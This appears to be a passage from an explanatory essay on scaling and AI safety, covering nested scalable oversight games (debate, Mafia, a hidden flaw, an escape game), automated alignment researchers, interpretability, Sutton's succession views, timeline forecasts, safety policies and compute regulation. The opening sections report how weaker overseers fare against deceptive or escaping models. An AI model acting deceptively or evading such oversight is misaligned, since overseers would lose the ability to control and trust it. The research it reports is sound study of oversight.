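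The team also modelled oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose a Guard beats an equally capable Houdini ten times in eleven, and the system it must oversee is 400 points stronger. If ratings in the game rise point for point with general ratings, a single stage succeeds 50% of the time. Two stages of 200 points succeed 58% of the time, but four stages of 100 points succeed only 52% of the time, because the added chances of failure outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps.

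With the best number of steps for a 400-point gap, their estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% for the hidden flaw and 9.4% for the escape. Debate's figure is much the highest, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Encouragingly for debate, better judges did better while stronger debaters gained no advantage. However, the main test used questions from TruthfulQA, which Ren and colleagues found to be largely a test of ability, so better judges may simply have known more of the answers. The models were also acting deceptively only because their prompts told them to, so the percentages are more a demonstration of a method than a forecast.

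### Automated alignment researchers

If compute can automate research, it could automate alignment research too. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of compute to run many of them. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, said in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that OpenAI had committed 20% of the compute it had secured so far and set a deadline of mid-2027. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. The company still wants to build automated researchers, but for AI research in general, and is aiming for March 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope such systems will produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear them.

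Leike moved to Anthropic, where he worked on the first strong results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem that Burns's team had studied and let them propose ideas, run experiments and try again. They report that the agents outperformed human researchers. According to an unsigned summary, *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*, people recovered 23% of the performance gap in seven days, and nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% after five more days, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents did best when each started in a different direction, and detailed instructions made them perform worse.

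*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, published by Anthropic in August 2026) reports a broader test. It covered ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). The agents had to find training methods and data that reduced each failure without making the model less capable. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks.

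The best automated methods beat the human ones. According to Anthropic, they closed 85% of the distance to a perfect score on deception, while the human methods closed 20%. The automated methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't seen, in long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve their results.

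The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers had to propose a method in one attempt, while the agents could test and revise theirs. It therefore shows the value of cheap repeated experiments, which is Sutton's point about search, more than it shows that the agents have better ideas. The tests on unseen benchmarks and larger models are good evidence that the agents weren't merely exploiting flaws in the scores. The paper's title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), is narrower than the blog post's, because a well-characterised failure is one that somebody has already learned to measure. The same limit applies to the earlier study, since calculating the gap recovered requires the correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman system wouldn't have.

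*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes what could go wrong when AI agents do alignment research that can't be scored. Even if the agents are honest and competent, they could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, because much of alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to check, such as judging whether the evidence shows that the next system is safe. Developers would then confidently release a dangerous system. That is worse than openly failing to find a solution, which would at least give them a reason to stop.

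### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity to find out how it works. In principle, this could reveal a bad motive that no test of behaviour would catch. Critics cite Sutton's claim that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex. They argue that looking for tidy human concepts inside a network repeats the mistake of early AI researchers, who assumed that a mind consists of ideas people can name. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in May 2025 that systems this complex may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp.

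The usual defence is that researchers no longer choose the concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite another network's activity as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers choose this form, but training finds the features. In 2024 Anthropic found millions of them in one of its Claude models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and larger autoencoders explained more of the model's activity.

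Interpretability tools still leave much of a model's internal activity unexplained. In 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When researchers replaced part of GPT-4's internal activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the compute. A dangerous motive could be in the part the autoencoder failed to capture.

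In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a linear classifier trained directly on a network's activity detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders, which are much more complex. That December the team argued for a pragmatic programme, in which researchers pick a task with measurable results and use the simplest method that works. Leo Gao of OpenAI replied by defending the ambitious programme, which aims to understand networks completely. He thinks complete understanding matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is honest or that it is pretending to be.

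Both programmes have a difficulty that the bitter lesson would predict. The pragmatic programme needs a score, so it is weakest on hidden motives, for which nobody has a score. For the ambitious programme, Gao's team trained networks in which nearly all the connections are zero, and found circuits that people could follow. Those networks needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary networks of the same ability, so no company would build its products that way. The team hopes to use them as simplified models of ordinary networks instead.

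The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, wants an algorithm to build up an explanation piece by piece within a compute budget, starting with whatever matters most for safety. The explanation wouldn't necessarily have to be readable by people. The approach therefore avoids the criticism that it looks for human concepts, but it is still mostly theory. Soares objects to the whole field for a different reason. He expects that anyone who understands a network well enough to see where its goals go wrong will first see how to make it more capable.

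### Sutton on the values of AI and succession

Sutton puts less weight on the bitter lesson than many people who build alignment strategies on it. When Patel asked whether millions of AI researchers might one day make hand-crafted methods worthwhile again, Sutton called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said it needn't apply to the next 70 years.

He has stronger views about where AI is heading. He thinks that digital intelligence or augmented humans will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now, and gives four reasons:

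1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton encourages people to be positive about designed beings replacing ones that merely reproduce, which he describes as the fourth great stage of the universe, after dust, stars and life on planets. He thinks people can choose to regard AI systems as their offspring and take pride in them.

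Patel accepted the four steps but didn't find them comforting. He said future people would be humanity's offspring too, but that wouldn't reassure anyone who expected them to be Nazis. He suggested giving AI systems sound values, much as parents teach children to be honest without planning their lives. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. He thinks people should concentrate on their own goals and families, and finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go a particular way. But he agreed that change should be voluntary.

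Disagreement about values is a good reason not to write one detailed morality into every machine, but a much weaker reason to give up on alignment, because a system can follow its user's instructions and tell the truth without a theory of ethics that everyone accepts. Sutton's fourth step also leaves out the possibility that alignment succeeds. If the most intelligent systems reliably did what people intended, the power they gained could remain under human control. His wish that change be voluntary is hard to reconcile with his claim that it is inevitable, since people can't meaningfully consent to something they can't refuse.

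## How belief in scaling shaped AI risk forecasts and policy

Scaling laws led forecasters to use compute to estimate when AI would transform the world, and legislators to use it to decide which models to regulate. Some of this work depends on something close to the strong scaling hypothesis being true, while the rest assumes only the much weaker claim that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.

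### Cotra's biological anchors

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a large share of AI safety research, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She released a draft report in 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the foundation had about $20 billion, so her answer was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. Unlike Moravec, who had asked when a cheap computer could run a mind, Cotra asked when someone could afford to train one.

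Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains her method. She first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms. She took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and considered six hypotheses about how much computation a comparable machine would need.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
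| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that needs up to 17 minutes of experience per lesson | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's processing power, with one parameter for each byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that needs 17 minutes to 12 days per lesson | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that needs 12 days to 32 years per lesson | 10³⁷ | 20% |
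| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The horizon is the amount of experience a network needs before it is possible to measure whether a small change made it better or worse. A network learning to choose the next word needs very little, but one learning to run a research project might need weeks. Cotra called the length of the horizon her largest source of uncertainty. She reserved the last 10% of the weight for the possibility that all six estimates were far too low.

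She then projected when a developer could afford that much compute. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output.

Multiplied together, these rates make effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grow about 2.5-fold a year. The medium-horizon estimate is about 10¹¹ times the compute of GPT-3. At 2.5-fold a year, closing that gap takes 28 years, which gives 2048. Cotra used full probability distributions and got a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Her model gave about an 8% chance before 2030 and a 78% chance before 2100.

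Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky summarized Cotra's method in plain language in *Forecasting transformative AI*. Its main assumption, he wrote, is that computing power is the bottleneck. He warned that developers must also find a way to let a model attempt the important tasks an enormous number of times, which might be prohibitively hard. The forecast therefore depends on something close to the strong hypothesis. If the kind of network that existed in 2020 can't become transformative at any size, Cotra's date is only an estimate of when the compute will be affordable.

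In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, mainly because she had decided that AI able to automate most AI research would be transformative enough. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper had shown that a laboratory could reach a given loss with less compute, which should bring a forecast forward. In Cotra's method it instead raised the compute needed for training, because she had fixed her network at the size of a brain and DeepMind recommended using more text per parameter.

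### Where the estimate went wrong

Alexander reviewed the forecast in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using a report card by John Crox. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year according to Epoch AI's data. (Cotra's long-run rates imply less than 3.6, probably because she expected growth to slow after 2025.) Underestimating algorithmic progress accounted for about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale, since algorithms improved efficiency 3-fold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold. At 10.7-fold a year, the gap of 10¹¹ closes in under eleven years, around 2031.

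Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on one study, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance had halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate, because researchers improve faster on a narrow benchmark than they might on a transformative task. Her adjustment caused about 30% of the error in the algorithmic rate, and the study caused the rest. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and later research found much faster progress on hard tasks.

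This fits what Gundlach and colleagues found, that the advantage of a better algorithm can grow with compute. It also makes the corrected forecast more fragile than it looks, because if part of the threefold yearly gain depends on rising budgets, a plateau in spending would slow both factors.

Alexander thinks that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to today's views. However, *Takeoff speeds update*, which describes Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model, attributes its new date of 2030 to both faster growth and a lower estimate of the compute that AGI requires. The lower estimate is based on how much AI research current systems can already automate. Davidson's framework, published by Open Philanthropy, also assumes that AGI will come from scaling up the current paradigm.

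The agreement of forecasters in 2026 is also weak evidence for Cotra's forecast, because they learned partly from her to think about AI in terms of compute. Nobody has yet built the system whose training compute she estimated, so her anchors remain untested. Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection has held up better. He argued in 2021 that transformative AI would probably arrive before 2050, because either deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra thought or researchers would find another approach in the meantime.

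### Counting orders of magnitude

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast AI progress by counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, without reference to the brain. He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by half an order of magnitude a year, about 3.2-fold. He added gains from "unhobbling", which means giving a model tools, human feedback and room to reason so that it can use abilities it already has.

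Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He expected effective compute to increase by the same factor again, about 100,000-fold, by the end of 2027, and thought it "strikingly plausible" that models would then do the work of an AI researcher. The two yearly growth rates he used give only a 10,000-fold increase over four years, so reaching 100,000-fold would require at least one of them to grow faster than its trend.

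Aschenbrenner's combined rate of tenfold a year was very close to the 10.7-fold that Alexander reports. The comparison with schooling is much weaker, as Aschenbrenner partly admitted, because a scaling law doesn't predict which abilities the next 100,000-fold increase will bring. He also saw a risk that training text would run out, since Llama 3 had been trained on over 15 trillion tokens and a cleaned-up copy of the public web held about 30 trillion. He expected laboratories to solve this problem, partly because their staff seemed confident.

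Two outsiders graded the essay in 2026, both with a lot of help from Anthropic's Claude. A two-year scorecard, also called *Situational Awareness* (2026), counted three predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. Two of the three on-track predictions were about inputs (effective compute and investment). The third was that models would outperform college graduates at knowledge work, which the grader judged from benchmarks. The prediction about AI researchers was still open.

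Jamie Harris, in *How did Leopold do?* (2026), called Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast his clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had predicted AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the most generous figure in March was $60 billion. The miss was modest, though, because revenue doubling every six months, as he expected, would have grown from $60 billion to $85 billion by the end of June.

### AI 2027

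*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) used a story to make the same kind of forecast. A fictional company, OpenBrain, trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and builds data centres for a 10²⁸ FLOP run, as quoted in *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025). AI then takes over the company's coding and reaches superintelligence within 2027. The team later noted that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario roughly followed lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

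In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%. At 75%, the scenario's year of takeoff would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. This assumes that events follow the same path more slowly, and that growth in compute and staff doesn't slow. Lifland and Kokotajlo do expect that growth to slow, which in February moved their adjusted dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

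The average also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about compute, and weighting every prediction equally raised February's average from roughly 60% to 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to weight each category equally. They wrote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that most of their uncertainty is about what level of capability a given amount of compute will produce. Aschenbrenner's forecast is weak on the same point.

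In later forecasts, they try to measure that relationship directly. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had previously used METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, to estimate the effective compute required. But nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, so they added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. They still use Cotra's calculation, but with these trends in place of comparisons to the brain.

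Ramez Naam objects to the data behind such trends in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He reports that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the original scenario implied. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has a smaller disagreement with the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks people should plan for both outcomes.

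### Anthropic and responsible scaling

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company argued that scaling would probably keep producing more capable systems, and that safety researchers needed to work on the largest models because some problems and methods appear only in them. This strategy depends on the strong hypothesis more than any law does, because a safety company would have no reason to spend billions of dollars building large networks if they could not lead to much more capable AI.

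In September 2023 Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, an idea it had developed with the evaluation group now called METR. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised that if tests showed a model had reached a level for which it lacked safeguards, it would pause until it had them. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published a similar framework in May 2024.

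OpenAI planned to test after every twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic after every fourfold increase and DeepMind after every sixfold increase. On GPT-3's curve, those steps cut the loss by about 3%, 6% and 8%. The schedules rely on dangerous abilities growing gradually enough for a test at each step to catch them, but not on scaling leading to AGI. If progress stopped, the higher safety levels would never apply.

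OpenAI and Anthropic weakened their safety promises as their models improved. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic applied its third safety level to Claude Opus 4 that May because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. But in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and would no longer stop development if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Belief in scaling helps explain why Anthropic made the promise and why it dropped it, since a company that expects larger models to be dangerous also expects a competitor to take the lead if it pauses.

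### Compute thresholds in law

| Rule | Training compute | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developers tell the government about training and safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Developers assess and reduce "systemic risk", report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | Duties began in August 2025 |
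| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning | Developers report critical incidents, and those with revenue above $500 million also publish a safety framework | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ | Large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The American order set its compute threshold about five times above GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it covered no known model at first. Officials who regulate models that don't yet exist must believe that larger models will bring new dangers. This belief is weaker than the strong scaling hypothesis, because a model can become dangerous in biology or hacking without being generally intelligent.

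Hooker argued in a 2024 essay that compute thresholds were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. She thought the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at a given scale. She also pointed out that developers can greatly improve a model after the main training run. Reasoning models have strengthened this objection because none of the thresholds counts the compute a model uses to answer, though California's does count the compute used for reinforcement learning.

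A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, developers in 2026 could match a 10²⁶-FLOP model from 2023 with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold of 10²⁵. Meanwhile, growing budgets push more models over that threshold. Epoch AI had counted over 30 by mid-2025. The European Commission can change its threshold, and California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year.

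Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the best defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts, outsiders can check the figure, and measuring it costs little. Testing for dangerous abilities is slower and can't begin until a model exists. They therefore recommended using compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve scrutiny, but not to decide which safeguards a model needs. The EU's rules come close to this approach. A company can argue that its model is safe despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

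Hooker makes a strong case against treating compute as a measure of risk, but a compute threshold used as a filter only has to catch most of the models that matter. It will miss small models distilled from large ones. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to cover some of these by including distilled models that cost more than $5 million. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed an earlier bill with a 10²⁶-operation threshold in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He signed SB 53, with the same threshold, exactly a year later.

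### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Officials gave military reasons, including weapons design and surveillance, so belief in scaling wasn't the only motive. But the rules limit chips by computing performance, which holds back AI effectively only if compute matters a great deal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

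Compute and algorithms can substitute for each other, which limits what US chip export controls can achieve. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year everywhere, a country with a tenth of its rival's compute is only about a year behind. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules and which Washington barred from sale to China in 2023. V3 came close to the leading American models at the end of 2024. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

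The 2026 scorecard of Aschenbrenner's predictions puts the best Chinese open models only three to six months behind the American frontier, though a reader replied that they were much further behind. Aschenbrenner had expected open models to fade and secret algorithms to give the United States a lasting lead, and the scorecard counts this as his one clear error. He wanted laboratories to guard their methods and models like state secrets, and expected the government to run its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

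A lead of a few months has some value even if compute only correlates with capability, because better chips also run more copies of a model for more users. It would matter far more if the strong hypothesis were true and AI were about to start improving itself, since the country ahead at that point might never lose its lead. Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy and speed depends on that possibility.
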